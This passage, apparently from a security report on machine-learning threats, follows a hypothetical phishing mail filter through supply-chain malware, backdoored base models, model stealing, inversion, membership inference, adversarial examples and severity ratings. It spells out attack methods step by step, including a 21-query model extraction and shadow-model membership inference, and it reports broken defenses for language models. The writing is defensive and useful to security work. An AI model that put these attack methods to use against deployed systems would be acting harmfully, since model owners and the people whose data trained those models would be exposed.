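The second case involved Hugging Face, a public model hub. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The repository copied the real model's description almost word for word and included a script that installed credential-stealing software on Windows computers. It had more than 200,000 downloads and was among the site's most popular repositories until Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer thought the download count was probably inflated, so we can't infer from it how many people ran the script. A high count is also poor evidence that a repository is trustworthy. Storing the weights in a numbers-only format would not have protected users, because the malware was in a separate script.

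Both attacks used ordinary malware instead of a learned backdoor, which fits Marshall and colleagues' view that the software a model depends on is the easier target. But malware is also easier to find than a learned backdoor, so the publicly known cases may understate how often attackers tamper with weights.

### Minimizing dependencies and training in-house

Marshall and colleagues advise teams to minimize their use of outside models and data where possible and to train all sensitive models themselves. Most companies can't train their own large language models, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the high cost of training strongly encourages sharing and reusing models, and many teams now start from a model someone else trained.

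The mail filter is small enough that the company could conceivably train it in-house. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens. If an average message had 400 tokens, the company's 250,000 messages a day would supply that much text in four months. But the model would then learn only from private mail, which increases the risk of exposing that mail. Adding public text would bring back the danger of poisoned web pages.

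In-house training would protect the team from a tampered base model or a malicious trainer, but not from a compromised library. The training job would use outside libraries for longer, and probably on more machines.

The team can apply the advice with less work by measuring what each dependency contributes. It can train a simple classifier on its own labeled mail, with no base model, and compare it with the full filter. If the simple classifier catches 94 percent of phishing and the full filter catches 95, the base model may not be worth the risk. If the gap is large, the simple classifier is still useful as a check on the full filter, because it can't inherit a backdoor from the base model. Analysts could look for messages that it classifies as phishing and the full filter classifies as legitimate, especially if they share an odd phrase.

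### Checks on outside components

A team that keeps its dependencies can still control which versions it installs by pinning them, which means specifying an exact version instead of accepting the newest. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. LiteLLM reported that its official Docker image, a ready-to-run package with pinned dependencies, was unaffected.

Pinning a dependency by version number alone is weak protection, because someone can move a tag to different code, as happened with Trivy. PyPI recommends lock files, which also record a hash of each package. The mail filter's team should pin the base model by hash too, since the hub's copy could change while keeping the same name.

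PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that blocks packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have skipped both malicious versions of LiteLLM. But pins and cooldowns can also delay security fixes, so the team needs to scan for known vulnerabilities and let urgent updates through.

The team already signs its own training data. A publisher's signature on a model or library helps establish who released it. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the attack. If OpenAI signed its models, users could check the signatures and recognize a counterfeit like the fake Privacy Filter. A signature doesn't show that the publisher trained the model honestly, so a malicious trainer could still validly sign a backdoored model.

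A bill of materials lists everything in a product. For AI, the list includes models and datasets as well as libraries, with their versions, suppliers and hashes. It is most useful after an incident. LiteLLM warned that some projects might have installed its malicious versions only because another dependency required LiteLLM, and a team with a complete list could check for this in minutes. Listing an entry doesn't verify it, so a supplier's false statement about how it trained a model would become part of the record.

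To guard against malware, the team should first install libraries and load models on an isolated machine with no passwords, user data or internet access. Malware like LiteLLM's would have little to steal there and no way to send it out. The team can then convert the model to a numbers-only format and copy just that file to the training environment. A learned backdoor would survive the conversion, so the team then has to test the model's behavior.

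For the mail filter, these tests should measure more than overall accuracy. The team can take phishing messages that the filter catches, add stock phrases or unusual characters, rewrite some in other styles, and see whether any change makes the score drop sharply. Passing these tests makes a crude backdoor less likely but can't rule out one with a well-chosen trigger.

### The mail filter's dependency inventory

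The base model is the hardest item to replace. The team builds every nightly model from it, so restoring last week's version wouldn't remove a backdoor that came with the base model. The team would have to retrain from a different base model on its stored messages, and should rehearse this.

| Item | Supplier | What it can affect | How the team verifies it | How the team replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
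| Base model | A publisher on the public model hub | Every nightly model and score; also the loading machine, if the file contains code | Checks the hash and any signature; loads and converts it in isolation; searches for triggers before and after training | Retrains from a second base model that it has already tested, and uses the simple classifier in the meantime |
| Public corpus | The corpus publisher and the listed websites | What the filter learns about phishing | Checks the publisher's hashes; limits the pages from each domain | Trains without it |
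| Training libraries | Open-source projects, through public repositories | Users' messages, each new model, and secrets on the training machine | Uses a lock file with hashes, a three-day cooldown and vulnerability scans; blocks internet access during training | Returns to the last safe version and replaces any exposed credentials |
| Scoring libraries | Open-source projects, through public repositories | Customers' messages, scores and the availability of the service | Uses the same checks, and also tests with malformed messages | Returns to the last safe version and replaces any exposed credentials |
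| Release tools, including security scanners | Outside developers | Credentials for publishing and deploying the filter | Pins the exact code by hash; gives each tool only short-lived credentials | Stops releases, replaces all credentials and switches tools |
| Storage account | The cloud provider | All training data, models and query logs | Reviews keys, links and permissions every month; keeps hashes elsewhere | Restores a backup held by another provider |
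| Outsourced training | None | Nothing at present | Reviews the supplier before signing any contract | Keeps training in-house |

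## Limiting what can be learned or abused through model queries

The dependency checks protect the mail filter from its suppliers, but its business customers can also do harm. Each customer is allowed to log in, submit messages and receive scores, and some attacks use only these steps. Marshall and colleagues observe that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to an API. They describe the risk as access that is authenticated but "inappropriate", and concede that there is a gray area.

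A login identifies the company that sent a message, but not why the company sent it or who else will see the score. The team also can't divide the model among its customers the way it could divide a database, because every score depends on the whole model, and therefore on other people's mail. At this trust boundary, the team has to consider what a customer could learn by combining thousands of permitted queries, even if each one is harmless.

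The table applies the main questions about access to the mail filter.

| Question | The mail filter's answer | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who can query the model? | Business customers with a secret key | A customer could share the key or resell access |
| Does it return raw confidence scores, or more than its purpose requires? | It returns the score with every decimal | A customer who only quarantines mail doesn't need them |
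| Can the team revoke access promptly? | Yes, by disabling the key | The customer's mail would go unfiltered, so staff may hesitate |
| Can a customer build a harmful product on top of it? | Nothing technical prevents this | The team can't see who uses that product |

### Copying a simple model with 21 queries

Model stealing means recreating a model from its answers to ordinary queries. Suppose the mail filter were a logistic model with 20 features, such as the number of links in a message. A logistic model multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a score s between 0 and 1:

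s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b))

Taking the log-odds of the score reverses the conversion:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

Each exact score therefore gives the attacker a linear equation with 21 unknowns (the 20 weights and the constant). Twenty-one queries are enough to solve for all of them if no equation follows from the others.

In the simplest method, the attacker starts with a message that scores 0.50, which corresponds to log-odds of 0, then adds one link and resubmits it. If the score rises to 0.62, the log-odds have risen to 0.49, which is the weight for links. The attacker repeats this for the other 19 features, then uses the original message's score to calculate the constant. The attacker has to know what the features are, but doesn't have to change them one at a time. Submitting 21 ordinary messages with sufficiently varied features would also work and would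 look like normal traffic.

Rounding the scores to two decimals does little to prevent this. A score reported as 0.50 could be anything from 0.495 to 0.505. Near 0.5, the log-odds change about four times as fast as the score, so the error in the log-odds is at most about 0.02. Each weight is the difference between two such values, so the attacker would still know that the weight for links is between about 0.45 and 0.53. Errors are larger near the ends of the scale, where a reported 0.99 can be wrong by 0.7 in log-odds, but an attacker can avoid them by using messages that score near 0.5.

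In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) carried out such attacks on models they had trained themselves. Copying a two-class logistic model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. Copying a model hosted by Amazon that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Rounding the models' scores to four or five decimals did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than attacks that used only the predicted class.

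The researchers also copied decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching tests and don't provide equations to solve. They used the exact confidence value to recognize which branch an input had reached, then varied the input to find the tests along the way. For a public spam-detection tree, this took 21,808 queries and produced a copy that agreed with the original 99.7 percent of the time.

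### Approximate copies of large networks

In a neural network, the log-odds are not a linear function of the inputs, so the attacker has to fit the weights by repeated adjustment. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 unknowns to 99.96 percent agreement using 11,125 queries, or five for each unknown. If that ratio held for a mail filter with 100 million weights, the attacker would need 500 million queries. That is more than five years of the company's own mail, and it isn't clear that the method would work on such a large model.

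But an attacker rarely needs the weights. They can submit a more manageable number of messages, record the scores, and train a new classifier to imitate them. The copy will make some different mistakes, but a competitor could still sell it, and a criminal could use it to test phishing messages privately. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which about 80 percent agreement between the copy and the original was enough to develop inputs that fooled the original. The attacker could do all of this testing offline, so none of it would appear in the team's query log.

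### Accusations of large-scale copying

Developers of language models call this kind of imitation "distillation". It is a standard way to make a smaller, cheaper version of one's own model, but most disputes concern companies distilling a competitor's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September 2026, it had attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relied on Bloomberg's reporting.

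US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the disclosures don't measure how widespread the practice is in China's AI sector. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the claims, and notes that critics could accuse American developers of training on pirated books and scraped articles. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders can't easily check how it linked the accounts to particular companies.

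If Anthropic's figures are right, limits on individual accounts have a weakness. The campaigns it reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million across 24,000 accounts), which a busy but honest user might also reach. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* relays two warning signs that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence described to CNBC: accounts that send thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and many new accounts that appear at once. He thought slowing the practice was worthwhile but stopping it completely would be very hard. Even perfect account checks would miss a method described by Tom's Hardware, buying conversation logs from people with legitimate accounts.

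### Products built on top of the service

Marshall and colleagues also ask whether a third party could build a façade around a model, meaning a separate product that passes its users' requests to the model. In their example, outsiders use a facial recognition API with weak access controls in an app that makes deepfakes. They classify this as neural net reprogramming, although such an app may need only ordinary queries.

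For the mail filter, the façade could be a website where anyone can paste in a draft phishing message and see its score. Criminals would edit their drafts until they scored below the level at which customers quarantine mail. The website's owner would be a paying customer who submits well-formed messages, and the filter would work as designed.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot of running a façade of this kind. According to Free Press Journal, the company forwarded requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's own. It allegedly relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, which would average fewer than six a day for each of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic identified. The users didn't know their messages were going to another company. In a similar case involving DeepSeek, Anthropic says it received working credentials for a Russian government database.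 Marshall and colleagues' question covers harm to Microsoft and its customers, but the people exposed in these cases were the façades' own users.

The guidance recommends strong authentication for both client and server, closing offending accounts, and a service agreement with a deadline for fixing reported problems. Closing an account is effective if the offender can't easily open another. The mail filter's team has an advantage here because business accounts with signed contracts are harder to replace than free ones. The team could allow resale only if the reseller attaches a pseudonym to each end user's requests. It could then block one abusive user without leaving the reseller's other customers unprotected. If an account looked suspicious, the team could first return verdicts without scores, which would keep the customer's mail filtered while staff investigated.

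### Reconstructing faces from confidence scores

Model inversion recovers features of the training data. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used it to reconstruct faces from models that had learned to name 40 people:

1. The attacker chooses one of the names the model can return.
2. The attacker submits a blank image and notes the model's confidence in that name.
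3. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels to find out which ones raise the confidence, and adjusts the image accordingly.
4. The attacker repeats this until the confidence is very high or stops improving.

The researchers asked paid workers to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs, or to answer that the person was not among them. For the simplest of three models, the workers were right 75 percent of the time, and the most skilled almost 95 percent. The attack was slow without direct access to the model. Tramèr and colleagues give a figure of about 20,600 queries per face for the simplest model, and Fredrikson and colleagues estimated 50 to 80 days per face for the other two.

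Rounding confidence scores worked much better against model inversion than against model stealing, because small changes to the pixels no longer changed the reported confidence. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded scores to the nearest 0.05, the faces became unrecognizable, and at 0.1 the attack produced no image. But they did not test attackers who adapt to rounding. An attacker could, for example, copy the model first and get exact scores from the copy. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face recognition model that returned unrounded scores, using 41,216 queries, and recovered all 40 faces from the copy. Inverting the original model directly would have taken around 800,000 queries.

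Inversion no longer requires much expertise. Dreadnode's *Model Inversion*, the documentation for a security testing tool, describes a ready-made attack that uses the 2015 method. It also describes a version that uses far fewer queries and recommends it for services with rate limits.

How much inversion reveals depends on what the model's classes are. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) explains that inversion produces an average of a class, not a particular training example. The faces were recognizable because each class contained photographs of only one person. When Shokri and colleagues inverted a model with classes such as airplanes and trucks, the images were meaningless. The mail filter has only two classes, so inverting it would at best produce a typical phishing message. That could help a criminal, but it wouldn't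 expose anybody's private mail.

### Testing whether a message was in the training data

Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose an employer suspects that someone leaked a confidential memo to a user of the company's mail service. If the user opened the memo, the label collector copied it to the training store. The employer, who is also a business customer, could submit the memo and look for signs that the filter was trained on it.

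Models often respond more confidently to examples they trained on. Shokri and colleagues exploited this difference as follows:

1. The attacker collects or generates data similar to the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains "shadow" models on parts of it, keeping track of which records each model trained on.
3. Using the shadow models' outputs, the attacker trains another classifier to distinguish records that were in the training data from those that were not.
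4. The attacker submits the record in question to the target model and gives the output to this classifier.

The researchers tested the attack on equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, so guessing would be right half the time. The targets included models trained on 10,000 purchase records each to sort shoppers into 100 classes. Median accuracy was 94 percent for a model built with Google's service and 74 percent for one built with Amazon's. Later work simplified the attack. *ML-Leaks* (2018) showed that one shadow model can be enough. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a method that uses no shadow models and was nearly as accurate. It treats high confidence as a sign that a record was in the training data.

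The attack was right 50.3 to 50.5 percent of the time on Shokri and colleagues' two-class models, about the same as guessing. These models return only one independent number per query, and the ones tested had not memorized much of their training data. The result is reassuring for the mail filter, but it is an average over thousands of records. A few records could be much more exposed, and an unusual memo might be one of them. The team can check by adding some invented memos to a test model's training data and then attacking that model.

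### What each control achieves

| Control | What it hinders | Cost to honest users | How attackers get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Attacks that need many queries | Delays when a customer has a surge of mail | Using more accounts, more time or a more efficient attack |
| Rounded scores | Inversion by small steps | Similar messages become harder to rank | Choosing informative queries, or copying the model first |
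| Strict input format | Incomplete queries that isolate one feature | Malformed but genuine mail gets no score | Sending complete messages |
| Minimal output | Solving equations from scores | Less information for setting thresholds | Sending many more queries |
| Dropout | Membership inference, in part | Usually small | Exploiting whatever the model still memorizes |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference, up to a provable limit | Lower accuracy, especially on rare cases | Copying the model, which it doesn't prevent |

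Rate limits are useless against the 21-query attack, because any workable limit would let a business customer send 21 messages. They are more useful for a large network, especially if the team also looks for customers whose queries follow similar patterns. This requires a query log, which needs the same protection as the training store because it contains customers' mail.

**Minimal output** would mean that the filter returns only "phishing" or "legitimate". Returning only the class raised the number of queries Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy two-class logistic models from 41 to about 2,050. At the same ratio, copying the 20-feature filter would take roughly 1,000 queries, which is still easy for a business customer. Shokri and colleagues found that returning only the class reduced the accuracy of membership inference on a purchase model from 92 to 66 percent, while rounding probabilities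 to one decimal reduced it only to 89 percent.

Customers may still want to decide how cautious the filter is. The service could store a threshold for each customer and apply it before returning the verdict. The team should limit how often customers can change the threshold, because a customer who could change it freely could submit one message under seven different thresholds and work out the message's score to about two decimal places.

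**Strict input formats** can make a model harder to copy. BigML, the service that hosted the spam-detection tree, accepted queries with missing features. If it had required every feature, copying the tree would have taken 42,324 queries instead of 21,808, and the copy's agreement with the original would have fallen from 99.7 to 87.2 percent. Strict formats are harder to apply to the mail filter, because criminals may write malformed messages and rejecting these would leave some phishing unchecked. Flagging them for the customer without giving a score would be safer.

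**Dropout** randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize individual examples. Marshall and colleagues recommend it, along with combining several models, as a partial defense against membership inference. Shokri and colleagues tested a related technique that penalizes large weights. On the purchase model, a moderate penalty cut the attack's accuracy from 92 to 77 percent and raised the model's own accuracy from 66 to 72 percent. A stronger penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 53 percent, but the model's accuracy fell to 63 percent. Moderate measures against memorization are a good place to start because they can also improve the model.

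**Differential privacy** is the only one of these controls with a mathematical guarantee. In addition to adding noise, it usually limits how much each training example can change the model. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

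A smaller ε gives more privacy. An attacker who starts with even odds about whether a record was in the training data can guess correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 52 percent for ε = 0.1, 73 percent for ε = 1 and 99 percent for ε = 5, so a team that claims to use differential privacy should also state its ε.

The team also has to decide what counts as one record. If ten users opened the same memo, the training store has ten copies, and protecting each copy with ε = 0.1 protects the memo only with ε = 1. Marshall and colleagues hoped that Microsoft's online platforms could eventually provide differential privacy automatically, much as its Visual Studio compiler adds security protections by default. A platform could add the noise, but the team would still have to specify that the ten copies count as one record.

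Shokri and colleagues warn that small values of ε can significantly reduce accuracy. For the mail filter, the loss would probably be greatest on new phishing campaigns, since the filter needs to learn from the first few reports. Differential privacy also does not prevent an attacker from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The procedure is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover all the weights.

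### Who should respond to membership inference

Marshall and colleagues classify membership inference as a privacy issue rather than a security issue because the attacker learns that a record was in the training data without obtaining the data itself. They include it because the two fields overlap, but they leave the response to the privacy team. This has some merit, since privacy specialists can better judge whether users agreed to this use of their mail and whether the company must notify them.

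However, the attacker often already knows the record, and the secret is whether the model was trained on it. Shokri and colleagues point out that if a model concerns a particular disease, learning that a patient's record was used to train it can reveal that the patient has the disease. The guidance obscures this by describing an example in which researchers predicted a patient's main procedure from details such as age and hospital. In Shokri and colleagues' experiment, that prediction was the hospital model's ordinary task, and the attack determined which patients' records the model had been trained on.

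The companion supplement to the bug bar also leaves responsibility unclear. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) limit it to malicious behavior that would lead to a security incident or a fix, yet they include membership inference. A security engineer could therefore find this attack assigned to another team and also listed among the problems to triage.

The privacy team may not have the means to respond. Security engineers at the mail filter's company would probably control the query log and the customers' keys, while data scientists would control the training job. If a security engineer closed the report of the employer's suspicious queries as a privacy matter, the log might expire before anyone in privacy read the report. The queries could also be part of an attempt to copy the model, which is a security matter. The security team should immediately preserve the log and restrict the account,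 while the privacy team assesses the harm to users and decides whom to notify.

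## Rating the threats and choosing mitigations

The mail filter's team now has threats from its data, its suppliers and its customers, and it can't work on all of them at once. Marshall and colleagues rate almost every threat as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, the SDL's four severity levels. The traditional parallels help to justify these ratings, because a security engineer can look up their severity in the ordinary bug bar. For the first seven threats, the table lists the parallels' severity, using the server ratings in Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*.

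| Threat | Traditional parallel | Ordinary rating of the parallel | Severity in the 2019 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input, to get a chosen wrong answer | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical if anonymous, Important if logged in | Critical |
| Altered input, to get any wrong answer or lower confidence | Temporary denial of service | Low to Important | Important |
| Targeted data poisoning | Trojaned host on the network | No direct entry | Critical |
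| Indiscriminate data poisoning | Authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset | Important, if lasting | Important |
| Model inversion | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Important for personal data | Important; Critical for sensitive or personal data |
| Membership inference | Data privacy | No entry | None |
| Model stealing | Read-only tampering, or information disclosure | Moderate or Important | Important if security-sensitive, otherwise Moderate |
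| Neural net reprogramming | Abuse of an account | No entry | Important to Critical |
| Altered object in the physical world | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical or Important | Critical |

### Forced misclassification and elevation of privilege

The ordinary bug bar defines elevation of privilege as running arbitrary code or gaining more privilege than authorized. A criminal who rewords a phishing message until the filter scores it at 0.2 does neither. That message gets through, but the filter treats everyone else's mail as before. Marshall and colleagues justify comparing the attack to elevation of privilege by saying that the attacker now controls the model, but they concede in their description of the threat that the result "isn't necessarily an access violation or EOP".

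The parallel is closer when the model's answer grants a permission. A face recognition lock that mistakes a stranger for the owner directly gives the stranger the owner's privileges. For the mail filter, the closer match in the bug bar is bypassing a security feature, such as a firewall. Microsoft rates that Important by default and lets teams adjust the rating.

A flaw in a real mail filter received a much lower score. Proofpoint's email protection product put its scores in message headers. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the model, and use it to write malicious emails that scored well. The flaw was rated 3.7 out of 10, or Low, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Intruder's *CVE-2019-20634* lists the components of that rating, which include a small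 loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. The rating reflects what the attacker learns about the model but not the phishing that follows. Under the standard formula, even a high loss of integrity would have raised it only to 6.5, or Medium.

Important is a reasonable starting rating for the mail filter. Low seems too lenient for a product that people buy to stop malicious mail, but the recipient still has to fall for the message, so Critical seems too harsh.

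### Targeted and indiscriminate poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning harms more people than targeted poisoning, but it can be rated lower because widespread damage is easier to notice. Suppose the filter quarantines 20,000 phishing messages a day, and random mislabeling makes it miss 5 percent of them. Another 1,000 then reach users every day. If users report a quarter of these, the daily total rises by 250, enough to set off even the simple alarm at 210 extra reports. The team can restore an older model the next day.

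Now suppose an attacker trains the filter to accept one invoice template and sends 40 fake invoices a day to finance staff. Ten extra reports won't trigger that alarm. After 90 days the attacker has delivered 3,600 fake invoices to the chosen victims, so the smaller attack has done more harm.

The order depends on quick detection, however, and in the guidance's own example of indiscriminate poisoning, the company trains on oil futures prices and has no users to report mistakes. The same break-in would also let an attacker alter the prices of just one contract or one week, and the team can't know in advance which attack to expect. It should therefore rate the access by the worst attack it allows. Microsoft applies similar logic to Windows, where a flaw gets the higher rating if an attacker can combine it with intended behavior to do something worse.

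### The bug bar supplement and the newer classification

As of March 2026, the version of the companion supplement by Marshall and colleagues on Microsoft's site describes nine threats but lacks the severities that should settle such questions for people who triage reports. It refers readers to a separate classification from the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of flaws in the company's products.

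MSRC introduced that classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). It requires stronger evidence than the 2019 guidance. The reporter has to show that a change to valid inputs consistently causes errors and has a security impact, because a wrong answer alone isn't a vulnerability. For poisoning, the reporter has to show an effect on the finished model. An attack that only affects the attacker is out of scope. The table compares the guidance with Microsoft's classification as of June 2026.

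| Threat | 2019 guidance | MSRC classification |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Critical or Important | Critical if it exposes another user's data or uses their privileges without any action by them; Important if they have to click; no severity if it only influences the output |
| Model stealing | Important or Moderate | Critical for confidential models, Important for other internal ones, Low for public ones |
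| Reconstruction of training data | Important; Critical for sensitive or personal data | Important for confidential data, otherwise Moderate or Low |
| Membership inference | None, left to the privacy team | Moderate for confidential data, otherwise Low |
| Data poisoning | Critical or Important | No entry |

MSRC's ratings for stolen models and leaked training data depend on how sensitive the model or data is. Microsoft puts customer data in the most sensitive of its four classes, so users' messages in the training store would count as highly confidential. The company would probably treat the filter's weights as confidential too, which would make copying the model Critical. Membership inference now has a security rating, so the privacy team is no longer solely responsible for it.

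The classification is less clear for a disguised phishing message. A triager who counts the stolen password could rate it Important, because the recipient has to click, but one who counts only the wrong score would give it no severity.

The 2026 version of the announcement no longer has the 2023 category for poisoned models and data, so a team that follows the supplement's link to look up data poisoning will find no rating there. MSRC can still classify unlisted flaws at its discretion, and it treats direct changes to stored weights as ordinary tampering. But the mail filter's team has no current rating for false reports from real users, so the severities in the 2019 guidance remain useful for planning.

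### Defenses against altered inputs

A threat's severity rating shows how urgently the team needs a mitigation, but not whether the mitigation works. Adversarial perturbation is a good test case for whether mitigations work because Marshall and colleagues recommend more techniques against it than against any other threat. In a phishing message, the perturbation could be a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, or a paragraph of harmless business talk added at the end.

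Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. In its strict form, the training job looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

For each example x with label y, the inner part finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss of the model f. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change. The team has to decide what counts as a small change, which is harder for text than for image pixels.

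Feature squeezing compares the model's output for the original input, f(x), with its output for a simplified copy, f(s(x)). If |f(x) − f(s(x))| exceeds a threshold, the input is suspect. The mail filter could simplify a message by replacing lookalike letters and deleting invisible characters. If the original scores 0.15 and the simplified copy scores 0.90, somebody has probably disguised the message.

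Feature denoising adds filters inside the network to smooth out the disturbance that a small change to the input causes in its internal features. The method comes from image recognition and has no obvious equivalent for mail. Marshall and colleagues report large gains from combining it with adversarial training.

With a certified defense, the defender calculates a radius r for a given input x and proves that the model f gives the same answer for x + δ as for x, for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r. If r covers three replaced characters, the proof holds for every such replacement but doesn't apply to a rewritten paragraph.

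#### How the defenses fared

Attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows what small change to the input would increase the model's error fastest. Many defenses only made the gradient useless. The model could still make the same mistakes, and attackers who knew about the defense found another way to cause them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the history of these failed defenses. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods, and a later review found that seven of nine defenses at one 2018 conference relied on obscured gradients. Both results came before Microsoft's guidance. Another team then broke thirteen defenses published between 2018 and 2020.

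Feature squeezing is also a detection method, and an attacker who knows how it works can adapt to it. The criminal rewords the message instead of disguising letters, so that the original and the simplified copy both get low scores. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison of attacks on image and text classifiers, treats such preprocessing as a partial mitigation.

Adversarial training has held up better, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it scales poorly to large models, often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and doesn't carry over to kinds of attack that the developers left out of training. Certified defenses need a lot of computing and typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice. According to the paper, no current defense combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

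Newer defenses have had mixed results. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defenses against printed patterns that confuse image recognition, a threat similar to the altered physical objects in the guidance. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defense, while another remained robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 defenses for language models.

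Some failures came from the testing tools. One family of defenses gives the model extra dummy classes to catch attacked inputs safely. Standard tools count an attack as a success when it pushes an input into a dummy class, although this doesn't harm the defender. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), these tools never search for a change that does real damage, so they greatly overestimate how robust the defense is.

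Two other studies concern services that return scores, as the mail filter does. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) found that adaptive attacks could bypass even the best existing methods of adjusting scores to mislead attackers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes adding a consistent bias to the scores instead of random noise, because an attacker can remove noise by averaging the scores from repeated queries. This defense did better than two others against the stronger of two adaptive attacks. But its designers ran that test themselves, and earlier defenses also looked strong until outsiders attacked them.

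Monotonic classification, though less famous, may be the guidance's most practical suggestion for the mail filter. The team builds the classifier so that adding harmless features can never lower a message's score. Suppose a phishing message has log-odds of 2, for a score of 0.88. In an ordinary logistic model, adding ten friendly phrases that each lower the log-odds by 0.3 would bring the log-odds to −1 and the score to 0.27. In a monotonic model the score stays at 0.88, so padding the message no longer works. The attacker can still remove suspicious features, and the filter loses whatever it could have learned from harmless words.

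### Mitigations that were ready and those that weren't

The table sorts the guidance's mitigations by how much a product team could rely on them.

| Status in 2019 | Mitigations |
|---|---|
| Ready to use | Access control; limits on queries and alerts; rounded or minimal output; input checks; closing accounts; daily statistics on training data; ordinary patching |
| Published methods that needed specialist work and testing | Adversarial training; feature squeezing; feature denoising; certified defenses; monotonic classification; data sanitization; bagging; RONI |
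| Research needs, by the guidance's own account | Differential privacy; homomorphic encryption |

Marshall and colleagues wanted researchers to test whether both techniques in the last row worked in practice before Microsoft relied on them. They set no such condition for the methods in the middle row, although the record of broken defenses gave them reason to. The mail filter's team should start with the first row. Most of those measures limit what an attacker can do with the model's mistakes, though they don't make the model more accurate, and an engineer can check within a day whether they work.

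### Ranking by impact or by likelihood

Teams have traditionally ranked risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argued that this method fails for systems of massive scale. With a billion uses a day, even a failure that occurs once in a million uses happens 1,000 times daily. Microsoft advises teams to prioritize risks by impact and use likelihood to decide how to respond. Rare, severe failures may need a person to step in, while frequent ones need automated controls.

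Multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't by itself prove Microsoft's point. If a severe failure has an impact of 100 and a one-in-a-million chance per use, and an annoyance has an impact of 1 and a one-in-a-hundred chance, the annoyance scores 100 times higher. A billion uses would multiply both scores by the same number and leave the order unchanged. But scale does raise the chance that the severe failure happens at least once. If p is the chance per use, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, this is about 22 percent for a day of 250,000 messages and practically 100 percent for a billion, so a system used that much needs a plan for the failure even though it is unlikely in any single use.

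Attackers make the estimate even less reliable. Perhaps one in a million ordinary messages would fool the filter, but a criminal who finds one can send it 10,000 times.

Likelihood ratings for new attacks are also little more than guesses. The risk assessment framework that accompanied Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (December 2021) suggests starting values for five attacks. The table converts them to numbers, with Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3.

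| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (altered inputs) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Model inversion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Membership and similar inference | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Extraction (model stealing) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Poisoning | 1 | 3 | 3 |

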